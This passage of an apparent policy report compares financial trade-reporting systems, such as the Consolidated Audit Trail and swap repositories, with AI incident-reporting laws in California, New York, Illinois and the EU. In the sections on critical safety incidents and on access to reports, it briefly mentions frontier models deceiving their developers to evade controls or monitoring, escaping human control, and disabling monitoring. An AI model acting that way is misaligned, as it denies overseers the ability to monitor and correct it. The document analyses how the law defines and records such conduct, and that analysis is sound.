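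Even Oliver Wyman, which reviewed the nickel crisis, had to collect its evidence afterwards. The London Metal Exchange (LME) ordered its members to give the firm their data (*Independent Nickel Market Trading Review Market Engagement* (2022)), and the review appeared in January 2023, ten months after the crisis. Oliver Wyman attributed the build-up of large positions partly to "the LME's inability to identify and address" them, according to City AM's *Long-awaited report delivers damning verdict on LME nickel chaos*.

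Without waiting for the review, the LME said in April 2022 that its inability to see private positions directly had contributed to the crisis, and it made members report them from 18 July. Oliver Wyman suggested that the exchange might go further and require members to tell it when a client's position passed a set size or the client missed a significant payment (South China Morning Post's *HKEX-owned London Metal Exchange should tighten rules*). A report of a missed payment is much easier to interpret than a file of every contract, and would have been far more useful on 7 March.

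### The UK pension fund crisis, 2022

British officials had much better data on the pension funds that nearly broke the market for UK government bonds (gilts). Many pension schemes had invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use swaps and borrowed money to protect schemes against falling interest rates. They do much of this borrowing through repo, which is short-term lending secured on bonds. When interest rates rise, gilt prices fall, and the LDI funds have to find cash or sell gilts.

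A fund might hold £200 million of gilts, bought with £100 million of its investors' money and £100 million of debt. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to investors' money, is 2. If gilt prices fall by 20 per cent, the gilts are worth £160 million and the investors' share only £60 million, so leverage rises to about 2.7. To get back to 2 without new money, the fund has to sell £40 million of gilts. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and they all have to sell more.

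This is roughly what happened after the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022. In *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Bank Underground, 2024), Bank of England staff reconstructed the funds' finances from records of swaps, repo loans and bond trades. The funds began September with £300 billion of assets and leverage just under 2. Leverage reached 2.7 in the week of the announcement and returned to its starting level by the end of October.

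The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had drawn attention to leverage in LDI funds in 2018, but the funds' buffers were still too small for such a fast rise in rates. The decisive warning came from the funds' managers. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, told Parliament that they had contacted the Bank on 27 September to say that several funds were close to failing. The Bank began buying gilts the next day and bought about £19 billion of them in just over two weeks. It judged that these purchases had stopped the spiral and given the funds time to strengthen themselves, and it had resold all the gilts by January 2023 (*Financial stability buy/sell tools*).

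Researchers then used the records to work out who had sold and why. In *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, Pinter (2023) found that the firms with the largest swap and repo exposures before the crisis sold the most gilts. Within days, the range of prices at which gilts traded had more than doubled, and trading had become more expensive for investors with no connection to LDI funds. The LDI sector sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms made 70 per cent of those sales (Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*). In *Fire Sales of Safe Assets*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) estimated that forced selling had pushed gilt prices down by about 10 per cent.

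Pinter's result is the best evidence in any of these cases that repository data could have supported a useful warning. The records already contained the exposures that determined who would have to sell if rates jumped, and a few firms accounted for most of the risk. Supervisors could not have predicted the tax cuts from these records, but they could have tested those firms against a larger jump and made them hold more cash. They had the data and a fairly good idea of the problem, but they mainly lacked a strict enough rule.

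It is harder to say how much the records helped during the crisis itself. *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2023) used them to measure how pension and LDI funds had behaved, but only ten months later. The Bank may have consulted the same records while planning its purchases, but Cunliffe's account gives more weight to conversations with fund managers.

### Research outside the crises

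Trade records can also be useful when no market is in trouble. *Shedding light on dark markets* (Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues, 2016) presented the European Systemic Risk Board's first maps of the EU's private derivatives markets, drawn from reports held by DTCC, with each contract treated as a link between two firms. In interest rate swaps, credit default swaps and currency derivatives, a small number of dealers and clearing houses were at the centre of the network. Such a map can help a supervisor decide which firms to watch. It is less useful for spotting a new Archegos, because a snapshot does not show which positions are growing.

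Other researchers used swap data to measure the effects of a rule. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, many standard interest rate swaps had to trade from early 2014 on platforms where customers could compare prices from several dealers. *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2020) studied dollar and euro swap transactions from before and after the change. Measures of how easily and cheaply customers could trade improved by 12 to 19 per cent, relative to a comparison group, in the contracts that moved most fully onto the platforms. Dealers competed harder, but some moved the euro swaps they traded with one another from the United States to Europe, apparently to escape the rule.

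This finding was clearer than any from the crisis studies, and it depended on a substantive rule. As with TRACE, the researchers had a comparison group only because the change affected some contracts more than others. If regulators had only collected reports, even for years, there would have been no such effect to study. Some of the most useful evidence may come only after a rule exists, though supporters of reporting-first oversight tend to treat the archive as a source of evidence for later rules.

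### Warnings that worked leave few traces

In all four crises, the records were more useful for explaining events than for preventing them. But these crises are a biased sample, because a crisis that officials prevent seldom becomes a famous case. If supervisors notice a dangerous position and persuade a bank to reduce it, the evidence stays in a confidential file. Suppose that ten dangerous positions build up and the records help supervisors reduce six in time. The public sees four disasters, just as it would if only four positions had built up and the records had never helped anyone.

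DTCC said that more than 40 supervisors regularly used its portal in 2012 to help manage government debt crises, company failures and large losses at banks. DTCC was promoting its own service and did not say what any of the supervisors had done differently as a result. Still, so many supervisors would be unlikely to use the portal regularly if its records were worthless. The published case studies have a similar bias, since ESMA and the Bank of England collect or use the data and have reason to show that it is valuable.

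The cases are also not equally good tests of whether regulators use the data they have. The LME could not see the private nickel contracts, and American regulators had no reports of Archegos's swaps, so neither had the relevant data to use. The London Whale, the European records of Archegos and the pension funds are fairer tests. In the first two, there is no sign that anyone in authority was looking for such a position in time. In the case of the pension funds, officials had identified the danger four years earlier and still did not prevent the crisis. Knowing what to look for may therefore be necessary for an early warning, but in the pension case it was not enough.

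Officials reading an archive of AI reports would know less about what to look for than financial supervisors do. Financial supervisors have seen many firms fail after borrowing too much or betting too heavily on one thing, so they can search for size, growth and concentration. Nobody has a comparable list of the signs that come before a serious AI accident. Early reports might help researchers write one, but until then an archive would probably help officials more in explaining accidents than in anticipating them.

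## How long reporting systems took, what they cost and whether rules followed

Financial regulators often took years to build an archive of reports. American dealers began reporting government bond trades nine months after the SEC approved the requirement, but they did not begin reporting swaps on single shares until more than eleven years after Congress ordered it. When a danger seemed urgent, regulators usually wrote rules without waiting for the data.

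### Six systems from mandate to first rule

The table compares TRACE and the main US swap repositories with four other American systems. Equity swap reporting covers swaps on the shares of single companies, the kind Archegos used. Congress put these swaps under the SEC instead of the CFTC. The Consolidated Audit Trail follows every order for shares and share options from when a broker receives it until it is carried out or cancelled. Treasury bond reporting extends TRACE to US government debt. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), a part of the Treasury Department that studies risks to the financial system, collects data on repo loans.

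| System | Trigger | Legal mandate | First reports | Usable data | Early rule that used the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 1998: SEC chairman calls for public bond prices | January 2001 | July 2002 | 2003 | April 2004: wider publication of trades |
| US swap reporting | September 2008: Lehman and AIG fail | July 2010 | December 2012 | Late 2014 for credit swaps, later for others | November 2018: who must register as a dealer |
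| US equity swap reporting | September 2008 | July 2010 | November 2021 | About 2023 | No clear example |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | May 2010: flash crash | July 2012 | 2018 (exchanges), 2020 (brokers) | 2021 | March 2024: statistics on how well firms carry out orders |
| Treasury bond reporting | October 2014: sudden price swing | October 2016 | July 2017 | 2018 | December 2023: central clearing |
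| OFR repo collection | 2008: lenders pull out of repo | July 2010 (power to collect), February 2019 (rule) | October 2019 | 2020 | No clear example |

The dates for usable data are rough. They mark when officials or researchers first did serious work with the data or dropped an older system for the new one. Errors often continued long afterwards.

The wait for the first reports depended mainly on how much detail officials still had to settle. Reporting on Treasury bonds started quickly because dealers could use TRACE, a system they had already used for 15 years. TRACE itself had taken 17 months to start, under an organisation that already supervised the dealers.

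The CFTC spent 17 of the 29 months between the Dodd-Frank Act and the first swap reports writing its reporting rules, and the rules still had gaps. In *A fragmented market with unfinished rules*, Davidson described banks preparing for a deadline that might be only months away while key parts of the system were missing. Reporting of interest rate and credit index swaps began on 31 December 2012, by which time 65 firms had provisionally registered as dealers, according to WatersTechnology's *Swap Dealer Registration, Real-Time Data Reporting Begins*.

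The SEC was much slower with equity swaps. It adopted a reporting rule in February 2015 but made the start of reporting depend on separate rules for dealers, which it did not finish until the end of 2019. Reporting began more than seven months after Archegos collapsed. One benefit of the delay was that the SEC could temporarily let firms use the format they already knew from the CFTC.

The OFR started with the repo loans that were easiest to observe. Its 2019 rule covered loans that pass through a clearing house, which already had records of them. In 2024 it issued a rule for loans made directly between two firms, and the first reports under that rule arrived that December, more than 14 years after Congress gave the office its powers.

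### Building the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent. SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to publish an explanation of this "flash crash", partly because no single record tracked orders across exchanges.

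Investigators had to combine several incomplete sources. Brokers answered requests for trading records through the electronic blue sheets, a system that had replaced paper forms in the 1980s. Legal settlements with the SEC in 1996 and 2000 had led to separate audit trails for shares and options. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), joining these records was slow and prone to error.

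The SEC proposed a single audit trail 20 days after the crash and adopted the rule in July 2012. Its staff is very unlikely to have designed the proposal in that time, so the crash probably sped up a project already under way.

The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to design the system together. According to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), they took 26 months to submit a plan and replaced it five months later. The SEC approved the new version in November 2016. In January 2017 the exchanges and FINRA chose a company called Thesys to build the system, and in February 2019 they gave the job to FINRA instead.

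The exchanges began reporting in 2018, and brokers followed in stages from 2020 to 2024. By September 2021 the data were reliable enough for FINRA to close its older audit trail. Regulators therefore waited about ten years after the crash for brokers' first reports, and another year for reports they could rely on.

### What the audit trail cost

The system cost far more than the SEC had predicted. The first row of the table is from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group whose members come mostly from finance, business and universities. The committee took the later figure from *Barron's*.

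| | SEC's 2016 estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the system | $65 million | About $1 billion |
| Running it for a year | $55.8 million | $248 million (2025 budget) |
| Records in a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |

Much of the rise in running costs came from growth in the amount of trading data. Options markets contributed heavily, as the number of price quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 244 billion in March 2025. The SEC's estimates imply a cost of about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget divided by the number of records in 2024 comes to about $1.60 per million. If the two counts are comparable, the SEC badly underestimated the number of records but overestimated the cost of handling each one.

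The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation instead blames the way the system was funded. The exchanges and FINRA set the budget, brokers paid most of it and the SEC paid nothing, so nobody who could cut the cost had much reason to. Later events partly support this view. A court struck down the funding arrangement in July 2025, and the SEC announced savings that September (Bloomberg Law, *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win*, 2025). Further changes in March 2026 were expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026).

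The revised budget for 2026 is $147.0 million, about $101 million less than the year before. A cut that large shows that some of the earlier spending was unnecessary. But some of the savings came from keeping records for a shorter time and processing them less, which would be a loss in an archive meant for research.

CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) allocates $77.5 million, more than half of the total, to cloud computing. An AI archive would need little cloud computing, because a few developers would send documents and test results instead of trillions of trading orders.

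### Disputes over personal data and funding

Under the original plan, the system would have collected investors' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers so that regulators could see who was behind each order. The SEC dropped that requirement in March 2020, before brokers began reporting. In February 2025 it exempted the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. In January 2026 it made the exemptions permanent and allowed the system's operators to delete such data.

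The American Securities Association, a trade group that led the opposition, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened the critics' case.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that removing the personal data from the audit trail did not harm the system's main surveillance work. The committee also wants to retire the electronic blue sheets as redundant, but regulators still rely on them for information that the audit trail no longer holds. If regulators lost the blue sheets too, they would find it harder to identify the person behind a suspicious order. AI developers will have similar worries about handing over the details of their models, and officials could avoid years of argument by deciding which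 details they need before they build an archive.

Funding led to separate lawsuits. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that charged brokers two-thirds of the cost and let the exchanges pass their own third on to brokers too. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the plan in court and won in 2025. The SEC approved a new plan in March 2026, and both challengers sued again within days.

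The dispute left the system short of income. Under the revised 2026 budget, fees are expected to cover $15.1 million of spending and reserves the other $131.9 million. That would leave $23.5 million in reserves at year-end, enough for about two months of spending.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, run the audit trail itself and ask Congress to fund it. Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same information. The 29 exchanges and associations now in charge would lose control, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Several large exchanges and trading firms had already supported funding through Congress. Annual budgets would press the SEC to control costs, but a hostile Congress could also deny the system the money it needs.

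### What the SEC did with the audit trail

The SEC relied heavily on audit trail data in four December 2022 proposals on share trading, according to *Government in the Dark* by SIFMA, a trade group for banks, brokers and asset managers. In March 2024 the SEC adopted the first of the four, which requires firms to publish better statistics on how well they carry out customers' orders. As with TRACE, the first rule to draw on the data was another disclosure rule.

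The SEC adopted a more substantive rule in September 2024, allowing smaller price steps for many shares and lowering the cap on exchanges' trading fees. It withdrew the other two proposals in June 2025. The audit trail therefore contributed to a rule on how markets work, but more than 14 years after the crash.

Outsiders could not check the SEC's analysis. SIFMA asked for anonymised data in February 2023, and the SEC replied that it would not start processing the request for at least three years. SIFMA's members had a stake in the proposals, but its complaint is reasonable, because when a calculation uses secret data, only the people who made it can find any mistakes. An archive open to independent researchers would reduce this problem.

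### Rules that did not wait for the data

The SEC's quickest response to the flash crash was a circuit-breaker rule, which it approved in June 2010, five weeks after the crash. The rule paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013 the exchanges replaced it with a more refined system of price limits. Regulators could write the interim rule early, without an audit trail, because everybody could see the prices that had gone wrong.

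Swaps are also a poor precedent for reporting first, because Congress chose both clearing and margin rules before anyone had filed a report. The Dodd-Frank Act ordered reporting and central clearing together. Dealers had to start clearing standard interest rate and credit index swaps in March 2013, ten weeks after the first reports and in the same month that O'Malia called the data unusable. Margin rules for swaps outside clearing houses took effect in stages from September 2016.

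Swap data later helped the CFTC adjust a rule. Firms that deal in more than a certain value of swaps each year must register as dealers, and the threshold was due to fall from $8 billion to $3 billion. The CFTC's data showed that registered dealers already took part in almost all swaps, so a lower threshold would have brought in many small firms for little benefit. In November 2018 the CFTC kept the threshold at $8 billion. The data helped prevent an unnecessary burden, but by then firms had been reporting for almost six years.

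### Treasury bonds, the closest case to reporting first

The Treasury market more closely followed the proposed order of reporting first and rules later. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell sharply and rebounded within about 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. Officials spent nine months reconstructing the event from data they had to request from trading platforms. Dealers began reporting their trades to the TRACE database in July 2017, and in December 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring central clearing for many Treasury trades and repo loans.

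The reports helped officials estimate what clearing would achieve. Suppose a dealer buys $100 million of a bond from one firm and sells $90 million of it to another. Without a clearing house, the dealer has to settle both trades, worth $190 million in total. A clearing house can offset them, leaving $10 million to settle. Michael Fleming and Frank Keane of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used TRACE data to study this effect in *The Netting Efficiencies of Marketwide Central Clearing* (2021). They estimated that clearing all ordinary Treasury trades would have cut dealers' daily settlement obligations by about 60 per cent around the market turmoil of March 2020, and by 70 per cent at its peak.

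But the data was probably not the main reason for the rule. Officials already knew from their 2015 investigation that fast-trading firms outside the clearing house did more than half of the trading on the main electronic interdealer platforms. The turmoil of March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to buy huge amounts of government debt, made reform urgent. Regulators also had the example of swaps, where clearing had been compulsory for years.

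TRACE also held no data on repo, a large part of what the rule covers. The OFR partly filled that gap with a pilot in which nine dealers supplied data on their direct repo loans for three days in June 2022. In more than 70 per cent of the lending against Treasury bonds, the lender had advanced the full value of the bonds, leaving no protection if their price fell. Some of these loans belonged to packages of offsetting loans, so the figure overstates the danger. The OFR published it seven months before the SEC adopted the clearing rule, and compulsory reporting of such loans began a year after adoption.

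The Treasury case is therefore moderate evidence that reports can improve a rule, and weaker evidence that regulators should wait for them. Nine years passed between the price swing and the clearing rule, and a second crisis occurred during that time. The SEC later postponed the first major compliance deadline to the end of 2026.

### A cyber reporting law still waiting for its rule

A duty to report is itself a rule, and officials can spend years deciding what it covers. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial fuel pipeline. The law requires organisations such as power companies and hospitals to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to define which organisations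 and incidents the law covers.

In April 2024, CISA proposed a cyber incident reporting rule that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations. Many comments asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and a shutdown at its parent department added to the delay. In July 2026, CISA expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

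The final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). By then, more than four and a half years after the law passed, only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA. CISA improved its voluntary form without waiting for the rule, adding more detailed questions and a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods in November.

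The same problem could slow a federal AI law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a framework that would replace state laws on frontier AI and require companies to report "critical safety incidents". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, cites the cyber law as a warning because officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report under it. She adds that there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers OpenAI lists, such as loss of control over a model. If Congress cancelled the state laws before the federal system worked, there could be years with no state laws on frontier AI and no working federal system.

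### How the delays compare with the pace of AI

AI models could change a great deal while officials prepare a reporting system. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 29 months between the Dodd-Frank Act and the first swap reports would cover about eight doublings:

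29 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 8, and 2⁸ = 256

If a model could complete one-hour tasks at the start, later models would be able to complete 256-hour tasks, which is more than six weeks of full-time work.

This illustrates scale but is a poor forecast, because the result depends heavily on the period used to measure the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. At those rates, tasks would grow to about 23 and 114 times their original length over the same 29 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but no trend this steep can last indefinitely. Brokers first reported to the audit trail 95 months after the SEC's rule. That is long enough for 26 doublings, which would turn a one-hour task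 into one lasting more than 30,000 working years.

The measure is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is or whether a reporting form still works. A form that requires the results of every safety test a developer has run could remain useful through several generations of models, while one that names particular tests could be out of date before the first report arrives. In January, METR itself had few tasks left that the newest models could not complete.

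Officials might also bring AI developers into a reporting system faster than they did swap dealers. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, compared with 65 swap dealers when American swap reporting began and hundreds of thousands of organisations under the cyber proposal. Officials could negotiate a reporting form with the five companies, or begin with a pilot like the OFR's.

A reporting system with few participants can still be slow to set up. Fewer than 30 exchanges and associations took more than two years to submit their first plan for the audit trail, partly because rivals had to agree on a shared system. A single agency with the power to set the format could avoid that delay. Legislators can also save time by writing the definitions into the law, as California did with SB 53. That law took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it.

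## What AI reporting laws require and who can read the reports

California could start collecting reports quickly partly because SB 53 requires little information. An incident report must contain only four items, and officials keep it confidential. New York, Illinois and the EU also rely mainly on incident reports and summaries of safety tests. No American law now requires companies to tell the government about training runs, although a federal programme briefly did.

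### The federal attempt to track training runs

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report planned or ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report the model's safety test results and how they protected its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

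In September 2024 the department proposed making these reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have had to disclose any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had or planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent it questions, which it would have had to answer within 30 days. Officials could have compared companies, followed each one over time, and learned about models before they existed, but only the government would have seen the answers.

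The department never finished the rule, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. A year earlier, the White House had said that companies were already reporting safety test results, and the department had run a pilot survey. Neither the White House nor the department published what companies reported, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports were accurate or useful. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, traces the high computing thresholds in state bills to the order's threshold.

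### Four reporting regimes

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in July and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

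In the EU, the AI Act sets out general duties and a code of practice gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, from 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
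| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, with a link to New York | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, plus others that officials designate |
| Reportable events | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four | Serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event |
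| Contents of a report | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same as California | Date, why the event qualifies, short description | Chain of events, root cause, corrective measures |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
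| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Public access to incident reports | None, but anonymised annual summary from 2027 | None, but anonymised annual summary from 2028 | None, but anonymised annual summary from 2029 | None |

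All three state laws count the computation used to refine a model after its original training toward the computing threshold. Every developer above that threshold has to report incidents, but most other duties, and the fines for failing to report, apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that used investors' money to train a model above the threshold but had little revenue would therefore have to report an incident, but would face no fine under these laws if it didn't.

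The fines are also small for the large developers that can incur them, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit probably matters more.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition of "critical safety incident" determines what goes into the state archives. California's SB 53 lists four categories (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York and Illinois adopted them almost word for word.

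One covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft or tampering, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of a dangerous model, the developer would owe California no incident report until somebody was hurt. Even then, the developer might never learn that the stolen copy had caused the injury. SB 53's section on whistleblowers defines the same term more broadly, to include thefts that lead to property damage.

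Another category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An autonomous cyberattack that cost hospitals $900 million but injured nobody would probably not qualify.

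The law also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". One injury is enough here, but none of the three states defines loss of control. If an agent misunderstood its instructions and hurt someone, the developer could argue that it made an error but was under control throughout.

Only the remaining category requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exception is sensible, because laboratories test for deception and would otherwise fill the archive with planned results. The requirement of increased risk is more troublesome, because the developer is the first to judge whether it is met, and officials may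 never see evidence of a deception that the developer considers trivial.

Because this narrow definition limits the states' archives mostly to disasters, the archives may stay almost empty even if frontier models often misbehave. Lawmakers would then learn little from several years with few reports, as in the earlier worked example.

The EU code is broader because it covers serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, with no minimum of 50 people or $1 billion. It also makes developers report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days even if nobody has been hurt.

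### Deadlines and the contents of a report

In California, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows only 72 hours, and that period can start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

Suppose engineers find suspicious logs on 1 March and conclude on 20 March that the model deceived them. If California treats 20 March as the date of discovery, the report is due there on 4 April. If the logs alone justified a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's deadline was 4 March. New York's stricter rule discourages developers from delaying a conclusion, but early reports will contain more false alarms.

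A short deadline helps alert officials quickly, but researchers also need to know what investigators later found. The state laws require only a brief account of the incident. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Reports do not have to identify the model, the safeguards that failed or the cause. State officials might add questions to their forms, but if they ask only for what the law requires, even researchers with full access to the reports could not reliably tell which failures recur.

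The EU code requires much more. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer must describe the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns it noticed, and what it did or recommended in response. It must also keep its records for at least five years. These reports would be fairly useful for research if researchers could see them.

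The state laws offer some ways to check a developer's account. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel as developers, so a company that an AI agent had attacked could send its own version. Officials must review developers' reports but don't have to review the public's. California and Illinois also protect employees who handle catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers or violations of the law. A whistleblower's report can reveal an incident that left no outside victim, somewhat like the second report of a swap, but someone has to be willing to take the personal risk of making it.

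### Training runs and test results

None of the state laws requires a report on a training run. A developer has to know roughly how much computation it has used, because that determines whether the law applies, but it does not have to disclose the figure. New York and Illinois require large developers to register, and both will publish lists of those registered. The registration covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts but not its models, so officials could not learn from these registries what the company was building.

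The EU comes closer to the proposal. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. The notice identifies a model that may still be in training. The developer has to send only one notice, whereas the Commerce Department wanted regular reports.

The state laws cover test results more fully, mostly through public documents. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full versions for five years.

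No state specifies which tests a developer must run or how to report the scores. One company might report that its model completed 40 per cent of the steps in a simulated attack, and another that its model gave attackers "limited" help. Readers could not tell which model was more dangerous. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers collect them automatically but would not make results from different tests comparable.

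Developers also use frontier models internally before releasing them, and these models may be the most capable that exist. All three states require large developers to send officials, every three months, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require officials to agree to it. These summaries are the nearest equivalent to the cancelled federal reports because they arrive regularly and can concern unreleased models. However, they are confidential, and they cover the risks the developer chose to assess, not the training run itself.

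The EU code goes further by setting standards for the tests. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators should have suitable access to the model, including versions with few safeguards where security allows. The code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. These rules limit the effect that Polinsky and Shavell described, because a developer cannot avoid a bad result by running no tests.

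Requirements for outside checks have been harder to pass in the United States. CSIS found that lawmakers added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and that New York dropped a similar one after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement, so from 2028 an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check each year whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and published reports. The auditor can see unredacted material, and the developer must publish the audit within 30 days, with redactions.

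The audit has two weaknesses as a check on an archive. It does not directly cover the law's section on incident reports, although an auditor might notice that a developer had ignored its own plan for handling incidents. The law also entitles officials to only the redacted version, so a private auditor may know more about a developer's compliance than the state does.

### Who can read the reports

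All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from their public records laws. California's legislature explained that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold details of a fault that attackers could still exploit. However, the exemption has no time limit, and the reason for secrecy is weaker once the developer has fixed the fault.

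State officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government. None of the laws creates a way for independent researchers to apply for access, even under strict conditions, or for developers to learn from one another's reports. Even if a laboratory reports in full a new way for models to disable monitoring, its competitors might still discover the same problem by accident a few months later.

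California's law requires only one regular account of the archive, an annual report. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't specify any statistics, such as the number of incidents in each category or how long developers took to detect them. It also doesn't require a summary of the confidential risk assessments.

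An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to publish the annual summary, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires officials to send it to the legislature and governor. Reports to the legislature usually become public, so the change may make little difference.

Aggregation is a more serious problem because totals from a handful of incidents contain very little information, unlike totals from millions of swaps. If the office reviewed three incidents in a year and reported that two involved internal use and one involved deception, a researcher could not tell whether one model caused all three or whether three companies had one each. Nor could the researcher calculate a rate without knowing how many models were running and for how long. More detail would help, but with only about five frontier laboratories, readers might easily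 guess which company was involved.

The annual reports in New York and Illinois will have the same problem, but they must also include any changes to the law that officials recommend, which directly links the archive to later rules. In California, the Department of Technology suggests changes, but it reviews only whether the definitions of frontier models and developers are still suitable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California depends on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions, while New York's regulators can write rules themselves.

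Confidentiality is supposed to make developers more candid, but it protects them only partly. Hoefer points out that a frank report may show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. An exemption from public records law does not make a report unusable in court. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the reports and can sue for violations. A developer's lawyers will therefore probably keep the description short, which the law allows.

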